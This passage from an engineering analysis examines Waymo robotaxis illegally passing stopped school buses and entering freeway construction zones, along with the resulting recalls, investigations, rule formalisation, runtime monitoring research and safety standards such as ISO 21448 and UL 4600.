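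By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations in which Waymo robotaxis passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district put the average at 1.5 violations a week. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), and said that Waymo refused.

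Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars have features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. The remedy gives staying stopped priority over moving aside, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had received it by 17 November.

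The recall does not account for every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. But *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports six cases dating back to May, three months before the release. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reports that Austin's 20th citation came on 1 December, two weeks after the remedy. Waymo cars passed Austin school buses again on 12 and 14 January 2026, and *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (Talk1370) describes another case on 25 March.

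In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the remedy was in place. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) says the total number of incidents is confidential.

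Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. If there had been 20 incidents in the 10 weeks before the remedy and 21 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. The count does show that the remedy did not end the violations.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. That period included about 20 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations at the earlier rate, so the improvement is probably real. But citations undercount violations. The first incident that Waymo attributes to the August software, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

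Waymo also told KSAT that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. That may be true, since people often break this rule too. Testing the claim requires violation rates per encounter with a stopped bus for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus.

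### A question sent to Michigan

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from video.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, as the Cruise car had, with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. The vehicle behind it followed.

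In the earlier cases in this report, human backup mostly failed because there was too little time. Here the car had already stopped in a safe place, and the agent could have taken a minute to answer. Asking a person makes sense in that situation, because people can often interpret a scene that confuses software.

The question, however, combined two others, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A car that receives only that word cannot determine which the agent meant. NTSB's account does not explain why the agent answered wrongly or what images the agent saw.

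The car also relied too heavily on the agent's answer. Suppose that the software and the agent would each mistake active signals for inactive ones in 1 per cent of the cases sent to an agent. If the agent alone decides, the car drives past a loading bus in 1 per cent of these cases. If the car may go only when both judge the signals to be off, and their errors are independent, the figure falls to 0.01 per cent. In practice the errors would not be independent, because both depend on the car's cameras and the car is most likely to ask when the images are unclear. The second check would still help, and a mistaken "Yes" would only make the car wait briefly.

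A latched design, which keeps a backup in control until a release condition is met, would be even safer. Once the car had stopped for a bus, it would stay stopped until the bus drove off or the car detected that the stop arms had folded in. The agent could help the car recognise a bus but could not release the car early. If a bus had broken down with its signals on, the car would need an exception, which a second agent could approve.

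The December recall changed how the software ranks two goals. On 12 January, the car drove on because an agent had given it a wrong answer, a problem the recall does not address. A recall can therefore work as intended without preventing every violation of the same rule.

Six vehicles passed the bus. Five were ordinary passenger vehicles, and the sixth, a Waymo car, was the only one to stop first. This supports Waymo's comparison with human drivers, but only for one street on one morning. It does not excuse the error, because a mistake in shared software or in the training of remote agents can recur across a whole fleet.

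The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account dates from March 2026, and the agency has since added the 25 March incident to the investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

Waymo noted in its recall filing that the sensors its cars use to detect and avoid people remained fully functional while the cars drove past the buses. Working sensors reduce the risk, but they cannot detect a child on the far side of a bus.

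Suppose a car passes a stopped bus at 25 mph. When the car is 30 feet away, a child runs out from in front of the bus at 10 feet per second, starting 6 feet from the car's path. If the software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.7 g, the car hits the child at nearly 20 mph, less than a second after the child came into view. Until the child appeared, the road ahead was clear, so a monitor that checked only for collisions with visible objects would have calculated a comfortable margin.

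Engineers could design the collision monitor to allow for a hidden child running out at any time. In this example, the child reaches the car's path in 0.6 seconds. The half-second reaction leaves a tenth of a second for braking, enough to stop only from about 1.5 mph. Such a monitor would therefore nearly enforce the school bus rule. The rule provides the same protection without prediction because the car is already stopped.

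In a separate accident in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, much faster than its car did. Even if that is right, collision avoidance made the collision less severe but did not prevent it.

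### The rule as a formal condition

To monitor a traffic rule, engineers have to turn it into a condition that a computer can evaluate. The Texas rule applies to drivers approaching from either direction. They must stop before they reach the bus and may not proceed until it moves, its driver signals them on or its visual signals go off. Drivers on a separate roadway are exempt. At time t, the duty to stop is

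K(t) = B(t) ∧ L(t) ∧ ¬S(t) ∧ ¬W(t)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". B is true if the bus has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off students, L if its signals are on, S if the car is on a separate roadway, and W if the bus driver is waving the car on. With x as the car's position, v as its speed and Z as the zone around the bus that it must not enter, the rule becomes

K(t) ⟹ x(t) ∉ Z(t)

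and, for a car that has already stopped for the bus,

K(t) ⟹ v(t) = 0

The second line is necessary because a car that stops and then creeps forward breaks the rule before it reaches the zone. Both lines are simple to check once K is known. K itself is much harder:

| Part of the rule | Why it is hard to observe |
| --- | --- |
| B: stopped for students | A bus waiting at a junction also stands still, and the bus may hide the students |
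| L: signals on | The lights flash, so a single image can show a lamp dark; other vehicles or glare can hide them |
| S: separate roadway | A raised median separates two roadways, but a painted turn lane does not, so the map must record the difference |
| W: driver waves the car on | The gesture happens behind a windscreen and may be meant for a child |
| Z: the zone around the bus | Its shape depends on where the car comes from |

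The last row matters for the Atlanta car, which came out of a side street and crossed in front of the bus. A formula that measured only the distance to the bus along the car's own lane would not have covered that movement.

A monitor also has to act before K becomes true. At 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car that brakes at a comfortable 0.3 g needs 136 feet to stop. If the red lights come on when the car is 80 feet away, it can stop in time only by braking harder, and at 20 feet it cannot stop in time. The safe set must therefore include a prediction of what the bus will do, based on cues such as its amber warning lights. The definition in NHTSA's information request goes further than the Texas rule here, because it covers passing a bus that is preparing to load, loading or finishing, as well as passing at any time while the stop arm is out.

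Each uncertain part of K can cause a false alarm or a missed violation. A car that stops for every stationary bus would block traffic at junctions, and one that stops only when it is certain about the lights would sometimes drive past children. Engineers might reasonably leave such a rule as a soft safety constraint on a test flight with a safety pilot, but a driverless taxi has nobody on board to do the pilot's job.

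### What Waymo has disclosed about enforcing the rule

Waymo's recall filings describe features and priorities within the driving software, followed by monitoring of the fleet to find violations afterwards. They do not describe a separate monitor that checks the software's commands against traffic law, though one may exist. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how Waymo measures its cars' compliance with school bus signals, and what criteria allow the software or a remote agent to decide to pass a bus.

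The August release shows what a separate monitor might add. The feature for not obstructing buses had been present before without causing this behaviour, but a change to the prediction software brought it into conflict with the duty to stay stopped. An independent check that blocked any command to move while K was true would have blocked the resulting command, regardless of why the planning software issued it, so engineers would not have needed to foresee the conflict.

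Such a check would have helped less on 12 January. If the monitor had taken L from the agent's answer, K would have been false and the car could have left. A rule monitor is only as reliable as its information about the bus, and it would probably have to share cameras with the software it was checking.

### When a safe vehicle fails its mission

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) used a simulation to test what happens when the monitored set covers only the vehicle's immediate safety. The simulated car's mission was to pass through certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach a goal before its fuel budget ran out. They corrupted the high-level commands. A faulty command might make the car skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted region without bringing it near another vehicle.

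Their monitor uses two sets. S_p contains the states in which the car keeps a minimum distance from other vehicles, a minimum time to collision and a minimum margin from the road's edge. S_m contains the states from which the car can still complete the mission within its rules. The monitor simulates each command for H steps and accepts it only if every predicted state lies in

A = S_p ∩ S_m

Otherwise a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Tsai and Hariri compared six configurations in 108 runs each, with the same traffic and faults:

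| Configuration | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission monitor, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Vehicle-safety monitor with prediction | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Collision-avoidance algorithm (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Combined monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% |

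The three configurations that monitored only vehicle safety detected no mission faults because their design did not include the mission's constraints. Their completion rates were not clearly different from the rate with no monitor, given an uncertainty of about nine percentage points on each figure.

The monitor in the second row applied the mission's rules only to the current state. It detected 41 per cent of the faults but did not increase the number of missions completed, because the car often could no longer recover by the time the monitor intervened. Looking ahead improved the results, and the combined monitor did much better when it predicted four steps (72 per cent) than when it predicted one (52 per cent). At four steps, it also rejected 8 per cent of acceptable commands in runs without faults.

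Even with the added constraints, success was far from guaranteed. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had started but could not rescue the mission, and 24 of these runs included a vehicle safety failure. Only six of the failed runs included restricted-region violations, although a 15 per cent violation rate across 108 runs would mean about 16. Some runs that entered a restricted region therefore seem to have counted as completed missions. A designer who treats such a region as a legal limit would have to count those runs as failures.

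The simulated monitor also had an easier task than a monitor for school buses, because it received the restricted regions as data. A real car may have to recognise a closed area from cones and signs.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo robotaxis entered freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, one passenger said the car had sped up despite the signs and lights.

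According to the filing, the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school bus defect, in which an otherwise reasonable goal overrode a prohibition. A car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid a hazard may satisfy every collision constraint at that moment, even if there are workers a few hundred feet ahead.

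In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The update improves recognition of construction zones, ranks them higher among hazards and slows a car that may have entered one. Waymo also added information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. Slowing down is a good response because the car can do it without being certain that it is in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

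On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the state's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways until it demonstrates effective corrections. The agency called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the US 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused commercial freeway rides in its other markets, and continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

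ASTM's coverage rule requires aircraft designers to prohibit flight where the aircraft's protection is inadequate. The Austin district had asked Waymo for the same kind of restriction during school hours, but its request would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day. A narrower restriction might have been easier to accept. School buses follow planned routes, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from particular streets when buses were due to stop there.

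### How ISO 21448 and UL 4600 treat unknown hazards

Two industry standards address hazards that designers have not listed. ISO 21448, which dates from 2022, concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the danger from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance is inadequate. It divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
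| Known | Reduce the risk by changing the design or restricting its use | Confirm that the system handles them |
| Unknown | Search for them through varied tests and field data | No action needed until someone finds them |

Developers can never show that the unknown hazardous group is empty, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and then keep monitoring the vehicles in service. When a new hazard appears, they add it to the known ones and repeat the assessment.

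A stopped school bus was a known scenario, since every state's traffic law includes the rule, but Waymo seems not to have known about the condition that triggered the violation, a prediction that the waiting car was obstructing the bus. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". It might be one for a single driver, but a fleet that covers two million miles a week can meet an edge case every few days, as Austin's 1.5 violations a week suggest.

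UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe. It includes long lists of topics for developers to consider, but the lists are not meant to be complete. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that test particular claims in the argument. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been injured, and the developers have to revise the design or the argument.

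Suppose a safety case claims that a car illegally passes no more than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. A suitable indicator would count violations per encounter, including violations that no police officer or camera recorded. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the claim holds would take about 30,000 encounters without a violation. An indicator based on injury crashes, the measure Waymo cites most often in its public statements, would not have counted any of the first 20 violations in Austin.
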